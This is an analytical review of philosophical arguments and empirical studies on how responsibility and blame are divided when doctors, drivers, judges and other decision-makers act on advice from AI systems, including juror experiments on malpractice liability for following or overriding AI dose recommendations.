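In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) compare diagnostic AI with a second opinion, which they define as a full diagnosis that another doctor makes with the same care as the first. If the two doctors disagree, the one in charge has to justify her final diagnosis, which she can do by exchanging reasons with the other. She can't do this with an AI system, because nothing she says about the patient will lead it to reconsider. In their view, software that highlights which features most affected an output doesn't solve the problem, since the doctor has to use her own assumptions to read those highlights as reasons. She therefore can't confirm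 or properly refute the recommendation, and the burden of proof falls on her.

Kempt and Nagel discuss a rival view that the system's output is just more evidence, so a conflict with it places no special burden on anyone. They reject this view because second opinions function as the assessments of equals. That is a good reason not to call the system's output a second opinion. But they also argue that the system can't be a peer, and if so, it is hard to see what its output could be except evidence.

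They also resist the idea that a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis by following an accurate system is somewhat less responsible for it. They argue that the system's accuracy does not explain a particular diagnosis, and that if doctors stopped making their own diagnoses, nobody could be held responsible for mistakes. The second argument shows why it would be convenient for the doctor to be fully responsible, not that she is. Even if she made her own diagnosis with care, she may have the excuse that a normally reliable system misled her.

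Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which another doctor must give an opinion if the AI's diagnosis contradicts the first doctor's. If the two diagnoses agree, nobody needs to do anything further. They defend the rule with an analogy. A doctor consults a colleague with an excellent record, who sends back a contrary diagnosis and dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think it would be wrong for the doctor simply to adopt the colleague's diagnosis. That seems right, but it would also be wrong to disregard it. The diagnosis is as good an indicator as it was when the colleague was alive, though the doctor can no longer discuss it with her to find out whether it rested on a mistake.

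Opacity causes the same problem in the hospital. Suppose the system flagged the man because an old sports injury had made a test result abnormal. If the doctor knew this, she could discount the recommendation and go back to 5 per cent. Without the reason, she has to treat him as a typical flagged patient.

*Agree to disagree* (Jongsma and Sand, 2022) objects that the rule treats agreement too leniently. A doctor who can't find out why the system disagrees with her also can't find out why it agrees. The two might have reached the same conclusion for unrelated reasons, or by coincidence. If she must justify taking a disagreement seriously, she must also justify treating an agreement as confirmation. The rule would then require another doctor's opinion in every case, and the hospital would save no time by using AI.

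The doctor's figures support part of this objection. When the system does not recommend admission, the probability of illness falls from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent (50 ill patients among the 6,985 it does not flag). She needs a justification for feeling reassured, but the system's record provides one. Another doctor's opinion is also much more likely to change the treatment of a patient with a 15 per cent chance of illness than of one with a 0.7 per cent chance. If she would otherwise send all 10,000 patients home, the rule of disagreement requires her to call in a colleague for 3,015 of them. If the rule also covered agreement, she would have to call one in for all 10,000, most of whom are almost certainly well.

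Jongsma and Sand's objection is much stronger where the errors are not independent. If the developers trained the system on diagnoses by doctors who share her blind spots, it will tend to miss the patients she misses, and its agreement should reassure her far less than the 0.7 per cent suggests. Pozzi and colleagues adopt the term "false confirmation" for cases where a clinician and an AI agree and are both wrong, none of which the rule of disagreement can catch.

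Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure, whether calling in another doctor, deferring to the system or overruling it. In their main example, a 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. His physician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor him without treatment, partly because the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding. Waiting for another opinion could delay urgent treatment, and the other doctor might suggest a third option. Deferring to the system would ignore what Dr Parker learned from talking to the patient. Overruling it would discard whatever it detected in the scan, and can be dangerous. They cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system.

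They suggest that Dr Parker might use the recommendation to reconsider, and perhaps settle on a short course of treatment. They also distinguish disagreements about what the evidence is from those about how much weight it deserves and which risks are worth taking. This distinction helps identify the fault, because a doctor who misjudges the risk has made a different mistake from one who cares too little about bleeding. But a short course is the right choice only if the combined evidence and the patient's wishes favour it over both alternatives. Choosing it merely because it lies between the two proposals would not be responsible.

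Opaque advice may also encourage defensive medicine. A doctor who follows a recommendation and is wrong can at least cite it in her defense, but one who overrides it and is wrong must explain why she dismissed a warning she had no way of examining. She may therefore admit a patient even though she believes, with good reason, that he would be better off at home. She would not be at fault for that belief, but she would be at fault for acting against it to protect herself.

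### Deferring on moral questions

The hospital can check the system's record because doctors usually find out which patients were ill, but nobody can check an advisor's moral record this way. If Adam's app tells him to let his father die, no later test result will show whether it was right. He therefore has no figures like the doctor's 90 and 27 per cent to help him work out how much weight to give the advice.

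Moral advice can still be useful as evidence. A manager who knows she tends to favour people who remind her of herself has some reason to give weight to an outsider's view of whom to promote, even before she hears the argument for it. She has evidence that her own judgment is unreliable on this kind of question, but she usually lacks comparable evidence that the outsider's is better.

People also have to justify moral judgments differently from factual ones. If the patient's family ask the doctor why she thought his risk was low, she can reasonably say that the system is right about most patients like him. But she can't justify her view that the risk was worth taking by saying that the system recommended it. Kempt and Nagel's demand for reasons is therefore more convincing for moral verdicts than for the diagnoses they had in mind. It also fits the claim by Landes and colleagues that someone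 who takes a moral verdict from another source will struggle with a slightly different case.

A recommendation such as "admit" usually combines the two kinds of question, because it depends on both an estimate of risk, where deference may be sensible, and a threshold, which reflects a judgment about how many needless admissions are acceptable to prevent one missed illness. Similarly, a system that ranks treatments by how long patients survive gives no weight to one patient's wish to suffer less. The doctor can defer to the system on the estimate and keep the moral judgment for herself and the patient, but only if the screen shows the probability or she knows where the designers set the threshold.

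### Whether people can tell how far advice has moved them

The doctor knew her initial estimate was 5 per cent, so she could see how much the recommendation changed it. Most people don't write down an estimate before they ask for advice, and they may not know what they would have concluded alone.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether people follow moral advice because of the reasons that come with it. In May 2023, they asked American participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Each participant first read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Some of the advice included an argument and some did not. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. They analysed the judgments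 of the 1,269 participants who correctly recalled the advice and its source.

| Source of the advice | Said pushing is right after advice in favour | Said pushing is right after advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice had a very large effect, but the effect of the argument was not statistically significant. Every participant received advice, so these figures compare two opposite recommendations and do not show how far either one moved people from the view they would have reached alone. The case was also imaginary, and people with no settled view and nothing at stake may go along with whatever they have just read.

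Participants rated advice as more plausible when it included an argument. Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the advisor's moral authority lower than people who thought it came from a moral advisor, but rated the same text as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, when it included an argument). Krügel and colleagues infer that people welcomed an easy way out of the dilemma and then justified taking it, using the chatbot's argument as the reason because they could not credit a chatbot with authority.

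That is a reasonable guess, but the ratings don't establish it. People who distrust chatbots may have followed ChatGPT only when they found its answer convincing, which alone would raise the average plausibility rating among its followers. Krügel and colleagues point out that ChatGPT had about as much influence as the moral advisor, but the two groups of followers could still have contained different kinds of people. A direct test would ask participants how much the advice had changed their judgment and compare their answers with the judgments of people who had received no advice. Without that test, the experiment gives reason to suspect that people misjudge why they agree with an advisor, but little evidence of how badly.

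People seem to care about an advisor's reasons when they choose whom to ask. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed them three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a participant who put family first, one advisor recommended family time because being present matters. A second also recommended family time, but because turning down the promotion now would leave her free for a bigger job later. A third recommended the promotion because the extra money would help her care for her children.

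Participants chose the third kind of advisor, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, 40 per cent of the time. They chose it about 10 percentage points more often than the advisor that matched only their decision, and 8 points more often than the one that matched both their values and their decision. The preference weakened when they considered using the advisors for new tasks. The share who wanted no advisor rose from 12 per cent for consultation to 38 per cent for letting the advisor act on their behalf.

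This could be good epistemic practice, since an advisor who shares your values but disagrees with your conclusion may show you something you missed. But "your decision" here means the option that best fit the person's questionnaire scores, which may not be what the person would have done. Park and colleagues also measured which advisor people preferred, not how far the advice changed their minds or whether they noticed the change. Their result is compatible with Krügel and colleagues' result. Someone might pick an advisor because its reasons sound like her own, then accept its recommendation without checking whether those reasons support it. Neither study tested whether people do both, but if this is common, a user's feeling that the argument persuaded her is weak evidence that she weighed it.

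### Blame by what each party should have known

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, try to make this kind of assessment formal. They represent a decision process as a set of equations that state how each quantity depends on the others. Changing one equation and recomputing the rest shows what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The blameworthiness of an action *a*, compared with an alternative *a′*, is the amount by which it raises the probability of an error:

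δ(*a*, *a′*) = max{0, P(error | *a*) − P(error | *a′*)}

They then reduce this figure if the action also saved money or effort. To assign responsibility for a particular error, they consider whether a human working alone would also have made it and whether the AI passed the case to a human. They judge the AI by what a responsible system should consider, including the possible benefit of asking for help.

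Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's main example is a simulation of pneumonia diagnosis from chest X-rays, in which a weaker image classifier stands in for the AI and a stronger one for the doctor. The weaker classifier decides alone when it is confident and flags the rest for the "doctor", so it is not strictly an AI advisor. The combined system made 158 errors. They assign the 73 that the "doctor" would have avoided to the AI and to whoever designed the flagging. They assign another 83 to the same parties, even though the "doctor" would have made those errors too, because the AI should have flagged those cases. They assign only 2 errors to the human, in cases that the AI flagged and the "doctor" got wrong.

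The 83 errors resemble the case of the doctor who ignores advice that would not have changed her decision, because in both a party falls short of a standard without affecting the outcome. But the framework doesn't apply the same kind of standard to the human, who is responsible for every flagged error simply because she made the final decision. By that rule, the doctor who correctly arrived at 15 per cent would be responsible for sending home a patient who turned out to be ill, however well she had reasoned. Applying the AI's kind of standard to her would mean comparing her with a competent doctor who had the same patient and recommendation.

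The formula can compare a doctor who ignores the system with one who updates correctly, where the error is sending home a seriously ill patient. If both have a threshold of 10 per cent, the first sends home 500 ill patients in 10,000 and the second sends home 50, so ignoring the system scores 0.045. If both have a threshold of 20 per cent, they send home the same patients and the score is zero. The formula measures how many extra errors a habit of ignoring the system causes across many patients, so it doesn't count a careless belief that leaves the doctor's decisions unchanged.

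## How observers divide blame between the person and the system

People who hear about an error assign blame even though they rarely know what the doctor knew or should have known. Psychologists study this by describing a case in which a person and an AI system both played a part and asking participants how responsible each was. The answers are evidence about blame, even when the question uses the word "responsible".

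### Shares and separate ratings

Some researchers make participants split blame between the person and the system on a single slider, as Leib and colleagues did. Others ask about each party separately, as Faas and colleagues did.

The choice of scale matters greatly for amplification. Suppose a doctor and a colleague make a bad decision together, and observers rate each one's responsibility at 60 out of 100. On a slider that divides responsibility between the two, they would give the doctor half. Now suppose she makes the same decision with an AI system instead.

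| Observers' opinion of the doctor | Doctor | Partner | Doctor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a colleague | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| With an AI, equally responsible | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| With an AI, less responsible | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| With an AI, more responsible | 75 | 50 | 60% |

On a slider that divides blame between a doctor and an AI system, the doctor's share can rise from 50 to 60 per cent whether observers think she is more responsible than before, less responsible or equally responsible. A slider also can't measure blame for a doctor who decides alone, because there is no system to share the blame. Detecting whether AI advice amplifies a doctor's responsibility therefore requires separate ratings for the doctor and the system, as well as a case in which the doctor decides without advice.

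### Drivers with a warning system

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) reports the earlier experiment closest to this design. Its 746 online participants read about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. The driver's car has an AI assistant, which is either active or inactive. When active, it gives advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The cars crash in some versions of the story but not in others. Participants rated the driver and the assistant separately, on a scale from −100 (completely disagree that this party is responsible) to 100 (completely agree).

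The researchers considered two hypotheses. If people see the assistant as contributing to the decision, they should hold the driver less responsible when it is active. If they see it as a mere tool, they should hold her just as responsible, or more responsible because she is better informed, as in the argument for amplification.

In a follow-up experiment, 194 other participants read a version of the crash story in which the warning device did not use AI. The table shows how much each party's average rating changed when the device was active rather than inactive.

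| | Driver | Device |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, crash avoided | −43 | +137 |
| Device without AI, crash | −17 | −14 |

Participants held the driver less responsible when the AI assistant was active. Their ratings of blame, praise and causal influence followed the same pattern, and it made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Yet participants consistently agreed that the assistant was a tool.

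Longin and colleagues conclude that people divide responsibility between the driver and the AI. After a crash, though, participants rated the active assistant 68 points below the driver. The published differences also imply that its average rating was negative, meaning that participants on the whole disagreed that it was responsible, but less firmly than they did for the inactive assistant. The driver with an inactive assistant can't have averaged more than 100 when the crash was avoided, and averaged 18 points less after a crash, so 82 at most. The inactive assistant averaged 143 points below that driver, so −61 at most. The active assistant averaged 47 points more than the inactive one, so −14 at most.

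Participants were much more willing to give the assistant credit than blame. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated the active assistant about as responsible as the driver, and 86 points higher than they did after a crash. Their rating of the driver hardly depended on the outcome. Longin and colleagues point to earlier research in which people also gave human advisors more credit than blame, perhaps because they see an advisor as more in control when things go well. People may also look harder for a bad intention before they blame than for a good one before they praise. The researchers recruited the crash and no-crash groups in separate stages, so they did not randomly assign participants to an outcome, but that alone probably doesn't explain the 86-point gap.

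The comparison with the device that did not use AI is less clear than the researchers suggest. They conclude that responsibility is shared only with AI. The device ratings support this, since participants rated the AI assistant much higher when it was active and the other device slightly lower. The evidence from the driver's ratings is weaker. Her rating fell by 17 points when the device without AI was active. The main statistical test found no significant effect (p = 0.156), but the reported 95 per cent interval for the fall, 6 to 29 points, excludes zero and overlaps with the interval for the fall with the AI assistant, 17 to 38. The paper's main text does not test whether the two reductions differ. People may be more lenient towards a driver with any active warning device, and calling the device AI may mainly change how they rate the device.

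An inactive assistant is also an imperfect stand-in for having no assistant. Participants may have assumed that the driver had switched it off and blamed her for that, which would make the active assistant seem to protect her more than it did. Longin and colleagues also did not vary whether the driver acted on the advice, so their result does not separate these two cases, though blame could differ greatly between them.

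### Punishing people who take or ignore advice

In a 2025 experiment with real money, Leib and colleagues compared following advice with ignoring it. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, some read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that urged either the selfish or the generous option.

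The researchers then recruited 633 evaluators, a representative sample of Americans, who could punish the decision-makers. For each decision, an evaluator could spend up to 20 of her 70 points, and every point she spent took three from the decision-maker. Evaluators knew what the advice recommended and whether a human or an AI had written it, but did not read it. Each evaluator judged all ten combinations of advice and choice. The researchers carried out one of the punishment choices made by each of a randomly selected tenth of the evaluators.

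| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Selfish, from a human | 4.35 |
| Selfish, from an AI | 4.33 |
| Generous, from a human | 6.21 |
| Generous, from an AI | 6.03 |

With the human and AI advisor conditions combined, evaluators punished a selfish choice about 20 per cent less if the decision-maker had followed selfish advice than if she had received no advice, and about 13 per cent more if she had ignored generous advice. Advice can therefore reduce or amplify the blame a person receives for the same act, depending on whether she followed it.

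Part of the increase may be a penalty for ignoring advice of any kind. Evaluators spent 1.92 points on average punishing generous decision-makers who had received no advice, but 2.24 points punishing those who had ignored selfish advice from a human. Punishing someone more for resisting bad advice is odd, but the effect is small. The gap between ignoring and following advice was 0.50 points for generous choices and 1.78 points for selfish ones, so evaluators were not just rewarding people for following advice.

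It is less clear that the evaluators were responding to a real difference in responsibility. The decision-makers already knew what each option would pay them and the charity, so they did not need the advice to learn the consequences. The advice may have reminded them of the charity or given them an argument, whereas the researcher in the argument for amplification learns about dangers she had not known. Leib and colleagues instead rely on attribution theory, a psychological account of how people explain behaviour. On this view, observers attribute a person's choice to her character when she resists persuasion, but can attribute it partly to the advice when she follows it.

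A selfish choice also differs from a doctor's error. The selfish decision-maker knew exactly what would happen, whereas a doctor who overrides a recommendation usually believes she is doing the best thing for her patient. Evaluators may be much more forgiving of an honest mistake. They may also pay less attention to advice when they judge a single case than when they see ten side by side, although the order in which they saw the types of advice did not affect the results in this experiment.

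### AI advisors compared with human advisors

Leib and colleagues expected evaluators to punish people more for following selfish advice from an AI than from a human, because a human advisor could take more of the blame. They found almost no difference. The 95 per cent interval for the difference excludes anything larger than about a third of a point, while receiving selfish advice from either source reduced punishment by one point. This is stronger evidence that the source made little difference than a non-significant result from a small study would be.

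The same evaluators also used a slider to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the advisor. Leib and colleagues treated this measure as exploratory. The table gives the advisor's share out of 100.

| Decision-maker's choice | Human advisor | AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, following the advice | 37.8 | 35.7 |
| Selfish, ignoring the advice | 15.9 | 16.6 |
| Generous, following the advice | 37.5 | 35.0 |
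| Generous, ignoring the advice | 18.0 | 18.4 |

Evaluators assigned the advisor about 20 points more of the responsibility when the decision-maker followed the advice than when they ignored it. Having a human rather than an AI advisor shifted the split by only about two points, and only when the decision-maker followed the advice. Leib and colleagues suggest that this difference may be too small to change what evaluators will pay to punish. They also suggest that the responsibility slider made evaluators think about the advisor, whereas the punishment task concerned only the decision-maker.

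The figures for ignored advice show another problem with the slider. An advisor who urges generosity has no obvious responsibility for a selfish choice made against her advice, yet evaluators assigned her 16 per cent. Some may have thought she should have argued better, but others may have avoided the end of the scale. A 36 per cent share for an AI advisor is therefore not good evidence that people consider it 36 per cent responsible.

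*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, an earlier study by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), based its cases on COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In one experiment, 200 participants read about judges who decided on bail after receiving advice from either an AI program or another judge. In another, 194 participants read about an AI program or a human judge making the decision alone. Each participant saw eight defendants, four with an AI and four with a human. Participants rated statements about the AI or human from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree) instead of using a slider.

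Lima and colleagues asked about eight kinds of responsibility. Participants held AI programs and humans similarly responsible for causing the outcome, and gave them similar blame and a similar duty to compensate the people harmed. But they rated humans higher on having the task, the authority and the skills to do it, and on having a duty to see that it got done. They praised human deciders more than AI deciders, by 0.46 points on the seven-point scale, but did not praise human advisors significantly more than AI advisors. Participants agreed most strongly that the advisor or decider should justify its recommendation or decision. They demanded this slightly less of AI advisors than of human advisors, and equally of AI and human deciders.

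Participants gave both humans and AI programs less blame and liability than any other kind of responsibility, so these ratings had little room to differ. Lima and colleagues explain the similar blame by a theory in which people first ask whether someone caused the harm and then, if it was unintentional, whether that party had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Participants thought that the AI had less duty and less ability to prevent the harm, so the theory seems to predict that they would blame it less. They may not have reasoned in those stages, or they may have blamed both humans and AI too little for the difference to appear.

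Lima and colleagues did not ask participants how much they blamed the judge who received the advice. The judges in their study always followed the advice, so the study can't compare following it with overriding it, as experiments with mock jurors do. It shows that people will assign some responsibility to an AI advisor, but not that they hold the judge less responsible as a result. The study also dates from before most people had used a chatbot that explains its answers, and participants may have pictured a much simpler program than a hospital would buy today.

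### People who work in a team with an AI

The most recent of these experiments seem at first to support amplification directly. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people in four studies to imagine a bank employee who assesses loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. An internal investigation finds that the team made an error, but participants were not told which of the two caused it. They used a slider to divide responsibility between the employee and the partner. In some versions they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else. The table gives the employee's share out of 100.

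| Study and error | Person judged | With an AI | With a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: discriminatory lending | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Study 2: falsified financial information | Other | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Study 2: wrong file numbers | Other | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Study 3: loans beyond customers' means | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Study 4: discriminatory lending | Other | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Study 4: discriminatory lending | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 |

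The employee's share was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI in every comparison. The seriousness of the error made little difference, and participants accepted a larger share with an AI even when judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues consider this striking, because people usually try to avoid blame and could easily have shifted it to the machine. In Study 4, participants assigned themselves about 9 points less than they assigned another employee, whether the partner was an AI or a colleague.

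But the studies do not show that the person becomes more responsible. In all four, participants had to split responsibility between the employee and the partner, and no study included an employee who worked alone. The person's higher share could mean only that participants hold an AI less responsible than they would a colleague, as in the example of the doctor whose share rose while her responsibility stayed the same. In Study 1, participants with an AI partner still gave it slightly more than half of the responsibility.

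Participants in Study 2 disagreed more about how to divide responsibility for the serious error when the partner was an AI. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, was about 23 points for an AI partner and 11 for a colleague. Most people seem to have split responsibility roughly equally between two humans, which is sensible when nothing is known about who made the mistake. An employee disciplined for an error made with an AI could therefore be treated very differently depending on who sat on the panel.

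Nyilasy and colleagues think that people give the human more responsibility because they see the AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose what it does. Study 2 measured this on a similar slider. Participants gave the human about 70 out of 100 points of the team's autonomy when the partner was an AI, and about 53 when it was a colleague. The researchers estimated that this difference in perceived autonomy could explain 5.3 of the 12.2 points of the effect on responsibility, or a little under half.

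This fits the philosophical idea that responsibility depends on control, but the evidence is indirect. Participants rated autonomy after dividing responsibility, using the same kind of scale for the same two parties, so some may have adjusted their second answer to match their first. In a stronger test, researchers would tell some participants that the AI could approve loans on its own and others that it needed a human signature, then check whether the two groups judged responsibility differently. Nyilasy and colleagues propose similar research and expect the effect might reverse if the AI had broad authority and the human had to follow a fixed procedure.

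The researchers also tested two other explanations. In Study 3, working with an AI did not significantly increase the threat participants felt to their self-worth, and those who felt more threatened accepted less responsibility. In Study 4, participants credited the AI with less of a mind than the colleague (about 3.6 against 4.6 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale), but this difference did not explain how they divided responsibility. The method slightly favoured the autonomy explanation over this one, because the researchers measured autonomy as a split between the two team members, as they did responsibility, but measured mind only for the partner and on a different scale.

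Unlike Longin and colleagues and Leib and colleagues, Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their studies, that is, publish their predictions and planned analyses in advance. The repeated result makes a chance finding unlikely, but all four studies rely on imagined scenarios at a bank. More importantly for the doctor, the AI in these scenarios is a teammate that assesses and approves loans with the employee, not an advisor to a person who has the final say.

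### Why the results seem to conflict

Longin and colleagues found that an AI assistant lowers a person's responsibility in observers' eyes, and Nyilasy and colleagues found that an AI teammate raises it. Both findings can be true because they are based on different comparisons. Suppose observers would rate someone's responsibility at 80 out of 100 if she acted alone, 65 if she acted with an AI and 50 if she acted with a colleague. Working with an AI would then lower her rating compared with acting alone, but raise it compared with working with a colleague.

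The size of the difference between AI and human partners is harder to explain. It is 7 to 13 points in one set of experiments, about two points in the slider ratings by Leib and colleagues, and absent from their measure of punishment. The person's role may account for some of this variation. Leib and colleagues' decision-makers had the final say, and when they followed selfish advice they kept about 62 per cent of the responsibility with a human advisor and 64 per cent with an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues' employees, when judged by other people, kept about 65 per cent with an AI but only 51 to 55 per cent with a colleague. The figures with an AI are very similar, so the two sets of experiments differ mostly in how much responsibility people kept with a human partner. People may see any advisor as subordinate to the decision-maker, but see an AI as subordinate even when the story calls it a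 teammate. This is only a plausible guess, because the samples and scenarios differ so much.

It would also fit Lima and colleagues' ratings, in which participants gave AI programs less authority than humans but similar blame. People may not consider authority very much when asked about blame alone, but they have little besides authority to base their answer on when asked to divide responsibility between two team members without knowing who made the mistake.

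| Study | How participants assigned responsibility | Comparison without an advisor | Can it show amplification of blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues | Separate ratings of the advisor or decider | None | No |
| Longin and colleagues | Separate ratings of driver and assistant | Inactive assistant | Yes |
| Leib and colleagues, punishment | Points taken from the decision-maker | No advice | Yes |
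| Leib and colleagues, responsibility | Forced split with the advisor | None | No |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Forced split with the teammate | None | No |

The two measures that can show amplification support a limited version of it. Longin and colleagues found that observers held the driver less responsible, and Leib and colleagues found that observers increased punishment only for people who ignored the advice. Neither found that advice increases blame regardless of how the person responds to it, although the argument for amplification might lead one to expect this. Human advice increased punishment for selfish people who ignored it by about as much as AI advice did, so there is no sign that the increase depends on the advisor being a machine.

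The separate ratings also suggest that observers do not divide a fixed amount of blame between the person and the system. After the crash, the AI assistant's rating rose by 47 points while the driver's fell by 28. With the device that did not use AI, both ratings fell. The units are rough, but the changes should have cancelled out if participants had only been moving responsibility from one party to the other. This agrees with the separate ratings that Faas and colleagues collected.

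Of these researchers, only Faas and colleagues asked about the people who built or bought the system. Someone who mainly blames the bank for installing its loan software, or the hospital for choosing a poor system, can't say so on a slider between the person and the AI. They may move it towards the AI as the nearest available answer. Some of the blame that seems to fall on the AI may therefore be meant for the bank, the hospital or the software company.

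## Whether overriding the system is judged more harshly than following it

In the punishment experiment by Leib and colleagues, evaluators were harshest towards people who chose selfishly despite advice to be generous. Legal scholars who write about medicine have mostly had the opposite worry, that a doctor who follows an AI system will fare worse in court than one who ignores it, at least when the system recommends something unusual.

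The fear comes from malpractice law. A court compares what the doctor did with what a competent colleague would have done, which usually means standard care. In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this test to eight scenarios that differed in whether a system recommended standard care, whether the recommendation was right, and whether the doctor followed it. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that doctors would face liability only if they departed from standard care and an injury resulted.

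Suppose a system recommends five times the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug. On Price, Gerke and Cohen's analysis, a doctor who gives that dose and harms the patient risks liability, while a doctor who gives the usual dose is safe from liability even if the larger one would have worked. The three scholars therefore thought the safest way to use medical AI was to confirm decisions doctors would have made anyway. Gerke gave the same advice in October 2025, as Medical Economics reported, though she added that jurors may come to see the use of AI as reasonable even when it departs from standard care. In *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), Price, Gerke and Cohen point out that the threat of liability for any departure from standard practice can hurt patients, because doctors are then likely to reject counterintuitive recommendations, including correct ones.

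### Four models of how jurors judge

American juries decide many of the malpractice cases that go to trial, so doctors' liability depends partly on whether ordinary people judge them as the legal analysis implies. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) sets out four models of how jurors might judge doctors. Each predicts differently which choice will seem more reasonable after a patient is harmed.

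| Model | System recommends standard care | System recommends nonstandard care |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | Accepting looks better | Accepting looks better |
| Follow standard care | Accepting looks better | Rejecting looks better |
| Follow both | Accepting looks better | Little difference |
| Discretion | Little difference | Little difference |

The fear about unusual advice assumes that jurors judge doctors by whether they provide standard care. Under the follow-both model, jurors give a doctor credit for providing standard care and for agreeing with the system. If the system recommends standard care, she gets credit for both by accepting the advice and for neither by rejecting it. If it recommends nonstandard care, she gets credit only for agreeing if she accepts it and only for standard care if she rejects it.

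Tobia and colleagues tested the models in March 2020 on a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

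*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on a court-appointed medical expert, whereas American juries hear experts hired by each side. The German laypeople helped to separate the effect of being a doctor from the effect of being German.

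The table gives the average ratings.

| Sample | Accepts standard advice | Rejects standard advice | Accepts nonstandard advice | Rejects nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the physicians' rating for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

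Participants in all four samples rated a doctor who rejected standard advice significantly lower than one who accepted it. For nonstandard advice, Tacconelli and colleagues found statistically equivalent ratings for accepting and rejecting in all three of their samples. Like Tobia and colleagues, they conclude that the follow-both model fits best. The legal analysis would predict that doctors are punished for following nonstandard advice, but none of the samples showed this.

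"Statistically equivalent" means only that the difference is reliably smaller than a margin the researchers chose in advance. They chose half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the American adults. That margin is generous, since even the difference between accepting and rejecting *standard* advice was only 0.71 points in that sample. The 90 per cent interval for nonstandard advice is more informative. It runs from −0.10 to 0.36, so any advantage from accepting was probably at most half as large as for standard advice. The evidence from the physicians is weaker, because each group had only about 60 people and the interval extends to 0.67. In the 2020 experiment, the 0.54-point difference for nonstandard advice counted as equivalent by the same kind of margin but was also significantly greater than zero.

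Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants, mostly for failing questions that checked whether they had understood the story. This left 761 people who had read about a doctor accepting advice and 595 who had read about one rejecting it. Uneven losses can distort an experiment because the people who remain in each group may no longer be comparable, but the researchers report that the results held when they included everyone.

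### Separating the dose from the recommendation

In these experiments, a doctor who rejects standard advice both goes against the system and gives an unusual dose, so comparing her with a doctor who accepts the advice can't show which of these lowered her rating. We can instead use the published averages to compare doctors who gave the same dose. The next table shows how much higher participants rated a doctor when the system had recommended the dose she gave than when it had recommended the other one.

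| Sample | Doctor gave the standard dose | Doctor gave the nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | +1.22 | +1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| German adults | +0.30 | +0.07 |
| German physicians | +0.24 | +0.76 |

Among American adults in 2023, a doctor gained 0.42 points by agreeing with the system, whichever dose she gave, and 0.29 points by giving the standard dose, whether or not the system had recommended it. If the system recommends the standard dose, a doctor who accepts gains both amounts, which produces the 0.71-point difference. If it recommends the nonstandard dose, a doctor who accepts gains 0.42 points but misses the 0.29 for giving the standard dose, so she ends up only 0.13 points ahead of a doctor who rejects the recommendation.

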